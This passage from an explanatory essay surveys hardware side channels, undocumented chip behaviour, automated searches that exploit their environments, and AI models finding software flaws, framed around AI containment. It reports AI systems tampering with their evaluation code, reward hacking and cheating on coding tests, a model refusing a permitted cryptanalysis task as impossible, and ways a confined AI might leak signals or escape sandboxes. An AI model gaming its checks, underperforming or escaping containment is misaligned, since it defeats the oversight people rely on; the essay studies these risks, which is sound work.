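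*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, CISPA, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, which are meant to protect a customer's rented machine even from the cloud company that owns the computer. The attack exploits a shared part of AMD's processors called the stack engine, which tracks the stack pointer, the address where a program keeps its current working data. Through a previously undocumented control bit, an attacker can move the stack pointer inside the protected machine to the wrong place.

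Much as the server in Dullien's linked list began reading one cell too late, programs in the protected machine treat the wrong data as their own. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this let the researchers recover a 2048-bit encryption key from a single faulty signature and bypass password checks. The flaw affected five generations of AMD chips, and AMD released updates in July and October 2025.

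StackWarp requires the attacker to already control the host computer, so an AI confined inside a virtual machine could not use it to escape. It would matter more if an AI helped run the cloud and customers relied on confidential virtual machines to keep their data from that AI.

Power saving can leak information too. Intel's AMX, an AI accelerator built into some of its server processors, switches off when idle, as many parts of modern chips do. Engineers call this power gating (NC State, 2025). Waking AMX can take about 20,000 clock cycles, or several microseconds, so an attacker can tell from the delay whether anything has used it recently. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025) used this delay to attack AI models.

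In some models, the input determines which parts of the network run, and therefore how the accelerator behaves. The delays can reveal which parts ran and help an attacker guess whether the input was in the training data. Spectre and Meltdown leak bytes stored on the machine, but *GateBleed* (2026) points out that no byte on the machine records whether an input was in the training data. Keeping the accelerator permanently awake stops the leak but uses about 12% more power. The published accounts of GATEBLEED and StackWarp describe only demonstrations by researchers.

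### Instructions and registers missing from the manual

An instruction for x86 processors, the family in most PCs and servers, can be up to 15 bytes long. That allows about 10³⁶ patterns, far too many to try. In 2017 the security researcher Christopher Domas presented Sandsifter, a program that narrows the search. It works out each instruction's length from how the processor reacts, then skips variations that change only the data and not the kind of instruction. This leaves about 100 million candidates, which take around a day to test.

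Sandsifter compares the instructions a processor accepts with those a decoder based on the manuals recognises. Domas found undocumented instructions in chips from Intel, AMD and VIA. Nobody outside the companies knew the purpose of most of them, and an unknown instruction isn't necessarily dangerous. However, on one processor that he didn't name, an ordinary program could freeze the whole machine with a single instruction.

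In 2024, a similar search by researchers at CISPA, the German institute behind StackWarp, found a worse flaw. They ran the same small programs on several RISC-V chips and looked for differences in the results. On one chip, a faulty instruction for storing data bypassed the boundaries between programs and wrote straight to physical memory. Any program could use this flaw, which they named GhostWrite, to take over the machine. The only remedy was to switch off the chip's vector instructions, which handle many numbers at once. GhostWrite was a bug, since memory protection forbids such writes, but the search method works whether or not the behaviour it finds is a bug. It requires a chip to experiment on and many unmonitored attempts.

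Attackers have used undocumented hardware registers against real victims. In December 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published its analysis of an attack on iPhones, including those of its own staff. Part of the attack bypassed a hardware protection for the most sensitive parts of memory by writing to registers that Apple had not documented and that its software did not appear to use. The write took effect only with a correct code calculated from the data. Kaspersky guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the feature for testing, but could not explain how the attackers had learned about it.

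The attackers could reach the registers only after using several software flaws to get deep into the operating system. Still, this is the best documented case of somebody using secret hardware behaviour in a real attack, and the attackers were evidently well resourced.

Using a chip beyond its documentation can also be legitimate. In February 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published DeepEP, a library for moving data between GPUs. Nvidia's GPUs have a fast way of loading data, meant only for values that don't change while the program is running. It may use a cache that isn't kept up to date, so it can return old values if the data do change. DeepSeek's engineers wanted to use it for data that other processors were constantly rewriting, and their early attempts sometimes gave wrong results.

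DeepSeek's engineers then noticed in the documentation that this cache and the GPU's nearest ordinary cache were the same. They guessed that an option for keeping data out of the ordinary cache would also prevent the stale values. In their tests on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the results were correct and the code ran much faster. DeepSeek openly described the technique as undefined behaviour and provided a switch to turn it off on other hardware.

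The switch was wise because GPUs don't always follow documented caching options. Lin and colleagues tried several documented hints about how the older A6000 should cache data, and found that they had no effect. DeepSeek's shortcut depends on a similar option taking effect on Hopper. Anyone relying on undocumented behaviour has to test it on the chip they will use, and the next model may behave differently.

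### Processors that get sums wrong

Some chips depart from their documentation by giving wrong answers. In 2021 Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* that they were finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. The cores worked most of the time but occasionally miscalculated without reporting an error. One core made a consistent mistake in encryption that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the text, but decrypting it on any other machine produced gibberish.

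Meta published a similar study that year, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. Its engineers traced the loss of files from a database to one core on one machine. That core returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but gave the right answer for 1.1⁵². The software used this kind of calculation to find a file's size before decompressing it, and skipped files whose size came out as zero.

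A 2023 study at Alibaba covered more than a million processors and found that about 3.6 in 10,000 produced silent errors. GPUs also produce silent errors. Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes six of them to silent data corruption.

Causes of faulty processor cores include manufacturing defects too slight for factory tests to catch, and wear over time. A fault may appear only at a certain temperature or voltage, or when the core processes particular numbers, which makes it hard to find and exploit. An attacker would have to run code on a faulty core, discover what it gets wrong, and find that the mistake happens to be useful. Engineers discovered these errors in ordinary commercial use, unlike most of the effects above, but nobody is known to have attacked a system with them.

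Attackers with enough access can cause errors in a chip that has no defect. In 2019 a team of European and British researchers showed that someone with administrator rights could lower the voltage of an Intel processor through an undocumented register until it multiplied incorrectly. Their attack, Plundervolt, used the wrong results to extract encryption keys from a protected area that even administrators were not supposed to read. Intel's fix let owners lock the voltage control.

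### Signals through the wall

Currents in a chip produce weak radio waves, and their pattern depends on what the chip is computing. A neural network runs its layers in order, and different layers produce different patterns. Xiao, Feng and colleagues used this in ModelSpy, which picks up a GPU's emissions with an antenna and reconstructs the design of the AI model the GPU is running. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports that ModelSpy works from up to six metres away, including through walls, with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that it identifies the layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy.

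A model's layer structure is much less valuable than its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but an attacker who knows the structure can build a similar model to practise attacks on. Other researchers have extracted weights from a GPU's emissions, but with a probe held close to the chip. There is no easy fix, since a chip has to move charge to work. One team reported GPU emissions to AMD a few years ago, and AMD replied that it had identified no effective mitigation.

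Spies have long used this kind of leak. According to a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed in 1943 that an oscilloscope showed spikes whenever an encryption machine elsewhere in the laboratory was working. The military was sceptical. Bell's engineers set up across the street from an army code centre in New York, about 80 feet away, recorded its signals for an hour, and recovered around three quarters of the secret text. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, wrote in his memoir that British intelligence read French diplomatic messages in the early 1960s from traces of the original text that had leaked onto a cable.

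In these cases, someone outside listened to a machine that was operating normally. A program on the machine can also send signals deliberately by controlling what the hardware does and when. In 2014 researchers at Ben-Gurion University made an ordinary computer transmit radio signals through its display cable to a mobile phone up to seven metres away, at 13 to 60 bytes per second. An AI that could run arbitrary code might do something similar without a network connection. It would still need a receiver within range and a person or program able to decode the signal.

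## Do automated searches find unspecified behaviour without being told to look?

Many of the researchers who found the hardware flaws above were looking for them. Automated searches have also found unspecified behaviour in chips, video games and testing software without being set up to look for it. The people running these searches usually wanted something ordinary, such as a circuit that could tell two tones apart.

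### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described that circuit in his 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small cells that engineers can rewire by loading a string of bits. In the chip's documented interface, each cell is a logic gate that turns 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Physically, a cell is a few transistors that amplify voltages, and its output takes a moment to settle at high or low. Digital designers can ignore the voltages in between because they follow rules such as letting a signal loop back to the cell it came from only at the ticks of a clock, which gives every cell time to settle.

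Thompson imposed no such rules, because he wanted the search to be free to use whatever the silicon could do. He gave it a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip and the task of finding a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for a 1 kHz tone and 0 volts for a 10 kHz tone, or the reverse. An engineer would normally count clock ticks during each wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while one wave of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

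The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing one circuit.
2. It loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated a score.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents that tended to be high scorers, often combining two of them and flipping 2.7 bits on average.
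4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations.

This comes to about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or two weeks of testing. There are around 10⁵⁴² possible strings, so the search tried almost none of them. It could succeed only because the scores told it which circuits were worth developing. The formula was

score = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of readings for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of readings for 10 kHz)|.

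Each reading was the output voltage added up over one burst, so a circuit scored higher the more its average output differed between the tones. Thompson chose slightly different values for k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit copying its input to its output would score zero. With equal values, the search got stuck on such circuits. An earlier scoring method, based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, had failed altogether.

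The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220 the best circuit more or less copied its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Some intermediate circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

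### What the unconnected cells did

Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting the result. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

In the best-known account, the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) wrote that there were five such cells and that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected them. In Thompson's own measurements, fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only some stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely impaired the circuit, but two connections that the circuit was using ran through that cell, so it was less isolated than Davidson's account suggests.

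Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later found that all of these cells lay on or beside the paths of timing-critical signals. Changing the delays on those paths in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The cells therefore probably fine-tuned the delays, an effect that is less mysterious but still undocumented.

Thompson and Layzell could not confirm how the circuit measures time. While the input was high, all activity in the circuit stopped within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. They ruled out several explanations, including very short pulses circulating unseen, interference between fast oscillations, and the chip heating itself. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips worked. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance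 in the chip slowly gained or lost charge.

The best circuit's score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to a different corner of the same chip, although people often say that it worked only on the exact piece of silicon where it evolved. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit did worse on a second chip of the same model.

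The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It had evolved at about 31°C, give or take 5°C. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In each case the output flickered for one of the two tones. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, calls the working range small by conventional standards.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) later found much greater dependence on the individual chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, they evolved a circuit on a modern FPGA to produce pulses at a chosen frequency, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Whitley and colleagues were still trying to recreate Thompson's tone circuit.

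To solve this, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly. Adding fresh random data to the tests of the key-value store from the first section works for the same reason.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Layzell built a circuit board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement through programmable switches. *The Evolved Radio* (2002), by Jon Bird and Layzell, describes using the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but the search had only ten transistors and the switches.

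In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only genuine oscillation, and the search never got started because random circuits almost never oscillate. He therefore added a reward for output of any kind, even noise:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant and f is the average frequency. The fraction f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds, so it rewards a steady signal. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. If f was 60 Hz or less, the circuit scored only a, so that it couldn't score any extra by picking up the 50 Hz mains hum.

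Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency kept changing. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds used for scoring. This happened partly because the scoring method rewarded amplified noise. But the circuits could exploit that only because the board could receive radio, which nobody had intended.

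Even the circuits that oscillated could depend on incidental details of their physical setup. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but worked again after being reloaded, whether the iron was on or off. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and failed without it.

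### Flaws in simulated worlds

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems that surprised their developers. It distinguishes badly chosen scores from flaws in the environment, meaning the game or simulator in which an agent acts.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a famous example of a badly chosen score. Players get points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers assumed that an agent trained to maximise points would learn to win races. Instead, it circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored 20% more on average than human players. The game was working as designed, so the case is weak evidence about unspecified behaviour.

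A game of hide-and-seek is better evidence, since the score largely matched what the researchers wanted. In a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps, one team of agents earned rewards for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

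Researchers were training a team of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The agents' scores were rising, but they had only learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in AI, which was quite good at fighting, then took over the units. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the case would have counted as a badly chosen score if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty instead, so the classification depends partly on the repair. A better criterion is whether the game itself worked as its designers intended. By that standard, surfing on boxes and leaving the control area are unspecified behaviour, but circling the lagoon isn't.

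In another experiment, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in the shooting game Doom. They then trained an agent entirely inside this learned imitation, called a world model. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, or made a fireball vanish as it formed. Real Doom doesn't work like that, so the strategy failed there. Unlike a player of the real game, the agent could see the internal state of the game it was playing, and Ha and Schmidhuber thought this made flaws in the world model easier to exploit.

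A search that finds no exploit doesn't show that there isn't one. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded 40% of the time, far more than earlier methods. It did this by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other creatures. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored the game better.

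### Programs that tampered with their own tests

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing faster GPU programs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate ordinary AI code into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. An evolutionary search then improves these programs by combining and modifying the best ones. Sakana reported that some of the programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions.

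Outsiders who tested the programs could not reproduce the claimed speeds. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana explained that some of the programs had escaped the check on their answers by exploiting the memory that the evaluation code used. Import AI (2025) compared this to marking one's own homework. A longer version of the statement, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, made the evaluation code more robust and said it would revise the paper.

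Google DeepMind had a similar experience with FunSearch, in which a language model writes and revises programs to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where in memory the evaluator kept the correct answer and replaced that answer with one that was easier to match.

These cases are more relevant to concerns about AI containment than the radio is. The evaluation code was supposed to assess the programs without being affected by them, but both ran on the same computer, and the programs could access memory that the evaluation code relied on. A stronger barrier between them would have helped. Neither case shows that a search could get through a barrier built to withstand attack.

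### Feedback and many trials

Each of these searches got its feedback from the system it ended up exploiting. Thompson measured a real chip, the hide-and-seek agents acted in the same simulator whose physics they exploited, and Sakana's programs ran against the actual evaluation code. The searches could also fail as often as necessary. No configuration could damage Thompson's chip, and an agent that lost a game started another.

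The search's score must also reward partial success. Suppose an exploit works only if 40 particular bits are all correct. If each test shows only whether the whole string works, the search will need about 550 billion tries on average. If the score rises with every correct bit, the search can flip one bit at a time, keep the improvements and finish in about 40 tries. At Thompson's rate of five seconds per test, the first search would take about 87,000 years and the second about three minutes.

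Real problems fall somewhere in between, but Thompson's and Layzell's searches both failed until they rewarded small improvements. Defenders can use this by giving an attacker as little feedback as possible. The password checker from the first section gave feedback by taking longer to reject a guess whose first letter was right.

Limiting the number of attempts helps less if an AI can practise elsewhere. How well practice transfers depends on the flaw. Thompson's and Whitley's circuits relied on physical details that vary from chip to chip, and the Doom agent relied on mistakes that existed only in the world model. Copies of a program, however, are identical, so if an AI has the same version with the same settings, a flaw it finds in private may well work on the original at the first attempt. None of these cases tested that, because each search either worked directly on the system it exploited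 or produced a result that failed when moved to another.

The cases also don't demonstrate intent. Thompson's genetic algorithm had no representation of the chip's documentation, so it couldn't have decided to violate it. Sakana's system is harder to judge because language models have a lot of information about memory and tests. But a program that skips most of the work and still passes will look extremely fast, so an evolutionary search will keep it even if the model produced it by mistake. A language model that deliberately looks for vulnerabilities is different because it can reason about a flaw before trying anything.

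### How common is this?

Collections of anecdotes are a poor guide to frequency. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories because they were surprising, and researchers supplied 16 of them. Nobody counted the projects in which the agent did the task as intended. For example, half of the runs in the radio experiment produced real oscillators, but Dharna and colleagues leave these out of their retelling.

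One of their own stories is evidence against their further conclusion that an AI system will reach outside its intended limits whenever this helps it achieve its goal. In Minecraft, a glitch can make an item appear in a player's inventory that the player hasn't made, and an agent rewarded for obtaining items learned to use the glitch. Another agent, which had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games, did not. The researchers thought that it already knew how to make basic tools properly. Since the fake items can't be used to make anything better, relying on the glitch would have meant missing larger rewards later.

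Reports are also biased in the other direction, because people can report only the exploits they notice. Sakana published its results before outsiders found the problem, and only a sudden jump in speed led a reviewer to notice that the key-value store kept no values. A flaw that made a program 5% faster might have gone unnoticed.

Studies that examine every run avoid the first bias, though they can still miss well-hidden exploits. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up GPU programs and other algorithms, comparing the score each agent could see with its performance on hidden tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated explicitly. In another set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30.4% of its attempts at AI research tasks. That rate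 is far too high to dismiss as a few anecdotes, but it applies to tests that were not designed to withstand a determined attacker.

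## Can current AI models find and use behaviour that nobody documented?

Operating systems and web browsers are a harder test than Sakana's evaluation code, which nobody designed to withstand attacks. Developers of operating systems and browsers expect attacks and have spent decades fixing the flaws that attackers find. In 2026, AI models found more than a thousand new flaws in these systems, mostly because researchers asked them to search for flaws.

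A result is stronger evidence that models can find undocumented behaviour when the model had to discover more for itself. The easiest task is to exploit a flaw that somebody has already described. It is harder to find a new flaw of a familiar kind, such as another place where a program writes past the end of an array. Inventing a new technique is harder again, and the hardest task is to discover a new kind of flaw, as the people who first described Rowhammer and Spectre did.

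### Exploits built from published fixes

Attackers can compare a program before and after a security update to work out what the old version did wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the new one. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model built 8 working exploits from 18 security updates to the Firefox browser. The model's Windows exploits cost roughly $2,000 each.

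Firefox's developers had supplied the most important clue, so this is weak evidence that AI can find behaviour nobody knows about. The result still matters in practice because, as Axios notes, most attacks target known flaws that companies haven't patched yet.

### The Linux kernel study

The largest published search for new flaws is OpenAI's study of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel decides which files, memory and devices each program may use. An ordinary program that can break those rules may gain root access, or full control of the machine.

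OpenAI ran the study in mid-October 2026 and published it in early November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. One group of AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. This left about 7% of the more than 40 million lines of code.
2. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
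3. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine. They succeeded with 1,724 of them, or 74.7%, in 30 hours.
4. Agents then tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines with a normal Linux distribution's protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits and another 291 programs that leaked information.
5. OpenAI grouped the root exploits that relied on the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws.

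The run cost $1,213,430 in usage fees, or about $1,280 per flaw. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis of the code explained only 3% of the findings that the agents failed to reproduce.

Progress has been fast. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the security researcher Sean Heelan found a single new kernel flaw with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. OpenAI itself compares against an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which developed 24 root exploits.

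The agents had almost everything that helped the searches in the previous section. They could read the source code, practise on exact copies of the target without raising an alarm, and tell immediately whether an exploit had worked. They also started with an account on the machine and permission to run programs. An AI that could only send text would first have to get a program on the target to run its code.

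OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a hardened kernel with fewer parts exposed to attack. It produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The hardening therefore raised the cost per exploit by less than a quarter. This comparison is rough because OpenAI spent far less on this kernel and the first few flaws in any program are usually the cheapest to find. In 2026, people had submitted 26 confirmed exploits of this type to the real kernelCTF.

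OpenAI's researchers concluded that, for now, any well-resourced person with an ordinary account on a machine without the latest updates should be treated as having root access. They recommend putting more barriers around the operating system, such as Firecracker, which gives each workload its own small virtual machine. Judging by the published accounts, though, all 948 flaws were new examples of familiar kinds.

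### A flaw in Java that depends on the processor

On 17 November 2026, the security company Calif disclosed a Java flaw, a smaller result that shows how software layers interact. Java is memory-safe, but the flaw was in underlying code that the language doesn't protect.

The flaw is in OpenJDK, the free software that most versions of Java are based on. Its Base64 decoder turns text back into the binary data it represents, and web servers use it constantly for logins and uploaded files. On processors with instructions that handle many bytes at once, OpenJDK uses a faster version of the decoder written for them. The faster version contained a calculation error, so a malformed message could make it overwrite neighbouring memory.

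Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) quotes the security company VulnCheck as saying that other processors use a different decoder without the error. The same Java program therefore had different undocumented behaviour on different chips, and testing on an ARM machine could not have triggered the flaw.

Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that Calif's Quang Luong found the flaw with OpenAI's Codex agent by directing it to examine the compiler, the cryptography and other complicated parts of OpenJDK. Most of the agent's early findings were useless, but after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting it identified the error in the decoder. Finding the flaw took about an hour in all, developing the first working exploit took two more, and the usage fees came to less than $200. ITPro's *Java4Shell* identifies the model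 as GPT-6 Cyber.

Calif took control of six widely used server products in their default configurations without logging in, and five more with a user account, though each product needed its own exploit. VulnCheck found that crashing an affected server was trivial but taking one over was much harder, because the attacker must carefully arrange the server's memory and use a second flaw that reveals memory addresses. Calif rated the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10, and Oracle, which maintains Java, rated it 8.1 on an older version of the scale. Nobody had reported a real attack by 18 November.

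### Browsers that expect hostile code

The best comparison for AI containment may be a web browser. Any web page can contain a program written by a stranger, so browsers run these programs in a sandbox, a barrier that limits what they can reach on the rest of the computer. Developers who want to confine an AI have a similar aim.

Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that in October 2026 Anthropic described five attacks in which an unreleased Claude model had combined several flaws. In one, opening a web page in Chrome on a Mac was enough to let the page start a program outside the browser. Google fixed 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, 13 of which could be used to escape the sandbox.

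This is much stronger evidence than the Sakana case because Chrome's developers built the barrier to contain hostile code, and an AI still found many ways through it. However, Chrome has to support a vast range of web features, and each one gives an attacker more code to work on. A channel that carries only plain text would expose far less code.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. Two months later, the AI research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

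To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerability reports from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was a useful check because its developers had already used several other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

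Epoch AI also noted that no good benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code. Anthropic has since published a test that partly fills the gap, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results. The test used 21 old bugs in which a program broke a rule it was supposed to follow, often an unwritten one. The models got the code from before each fix and had to submit an input that would make the fixed and unfixed versions behave differently.

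With the same method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these results came from memory. When Anthropic asked about the bugs without showing any code, the newer models recalled most of those disclosed by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found 0, Opus 4.5 found 1 and Mythos 5.2 found 5. So newer models are better at finding flaws, and the increase in reports wasn't only due to spending.

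When the researchers told Mythos 5 which unwritten rule each program was supposed to follow, its score rose from 11 to 20. For about half the bugs, the hard part was working out what the developers had wanted, so the requirement gap can hinder attackers too.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, found none of the bugs without this help and only one with it, even though a language model assisted. A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but it can't recognise a wrong answer without the right one to compare it with. The models that read the code could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and the researchers scored the inputs only after the attempt ended. Thompson's genetic algorithm could not have made progress under those conditions because it needed a score for every circuit. Withholding feedback is therefore a weaker defence against a model that can read the source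 code and reason about it.

Anthropic then found new bugs with the same methods. One could have let unverified firmware past Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. Others were in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. People rely on all three to enforce guarantees about other software.

### New techniques, but no new kind of flaw

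OpenAI's researchers sampled 166 of the Linux exploits and found 10 techniques they had never seen. They showed these to outside experts on attacking the kernel, who didn't know them either. In Dullien's terms, the agents had found new ways to program the weird machine. OpenAI is keeping the details secret for safety reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the techniques are minor variations or would work against many other flaws.

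Cryptography provides clearer examples. These concern mathematical weaknesses rather than the behaviour of a running machine, but they test whether a model can have an idea that experts missed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes two attacks by Mythos Preview that cost about $100,000 each.

In 60 hours, Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. It found and used a symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on, which experts had not noticed in over two years of review. One of its agents tried to dismiss the idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

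The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its type, that had been weakened by using 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The model's new method was 200 to 800 times better than earlier attacks. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that further progress was impossible, and began looking for original ideas only after the researcher encouraged it. A model's assessment that a system is secure may therefore be unreliable.

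No AI seems to have discovered a new kind of flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new classes of vulnerability. Finding a new class is a high standard, because most human security researchers never do it either. The tests also favour familiar kinds of flaw. A new kind may first appear as a strange effect with no obvious use, and an agent that scores by gaining root access has little reason to investigate such an effect.

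### Does AI have less of an advantage in hardware?

AI will probably be less effective against hardware than against software. A model can read a program's source code and run thousands of exact copies, but chip makers usually keep their designs secret. Effects such as the traces that Spectre leaves in a cache don't appear in the code, so somebody has to measure them on a real chip. The measurements are noisy and slow, and the results may not apply to the next version of the chip. Running a thousand experiments at once may also require a thousand chips.

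In Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, the difficulty is easy to see. They asked AI agents to write working demonstrations of processor attacks that were already public, which is the easiest task on the scale. One experiment used Qwen3-Coder, an open model from 2025, to demonstrate the original Spectre attack on an ARM server chip:

| What the agents had | Successful runs out of 10 |
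|---|---|
| One agent with tools for measuring the chip | 0 |
| The same, plus written guidance on the attack | 5 |
| Two agents with the guidance but no measuring tools | 1 |
| Two agents with the guidance and the tools | 7 |

Without guidance, the agent put important steps in the wrong order and then blamed its failures on noise or the chip's defences. The agents that lacked measuring tools relied on assumptions that didn't fit the chip. For instance, the time difference between cached and uncached reads was nearly ten times smaller on this ARM chip than on the x86 chips that most examples were written for.

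These models are now old, and later results are better. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents remote access to processors and asked them questions about undocumented features that matter for Spectre attacks, such as how many return addresses the processor stores. The agents designed experiments, wrote the test programs and interpreted the measurements. They answered 81.3% of the questions correctly per attempt on a commercial RISC-V chip and 83% on a simulated one.

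Much of the commercial chip's design is public, so some of the answers may have been in the training data of the agents' model. The simulated processor is a better test because Lyu and colleagues kept changing its settings and hid them from the agents, but it has none of the electrical noise of a real chip. The agents also tended to accept the first explanation that fitted their data, so the researchers had to add a program that rejected conclusions without enough evidence.

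This weakens the argument about measurement, since the agents uploaded programs over a network and read the results without having to touch the chips. But people had supplied all the questions, which came from attacks that were already understood.

Side channels in software are easier for language models to find because the models can start from documentation. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used models to look for system functions on the iPhone that reveal what the user is doing. An ordinary app can read statistics about the whole phone, such as memory use. A model suggested which statistics might reveal the user's activity, and a separate step checked each suggestion against the documentation and by experiment.

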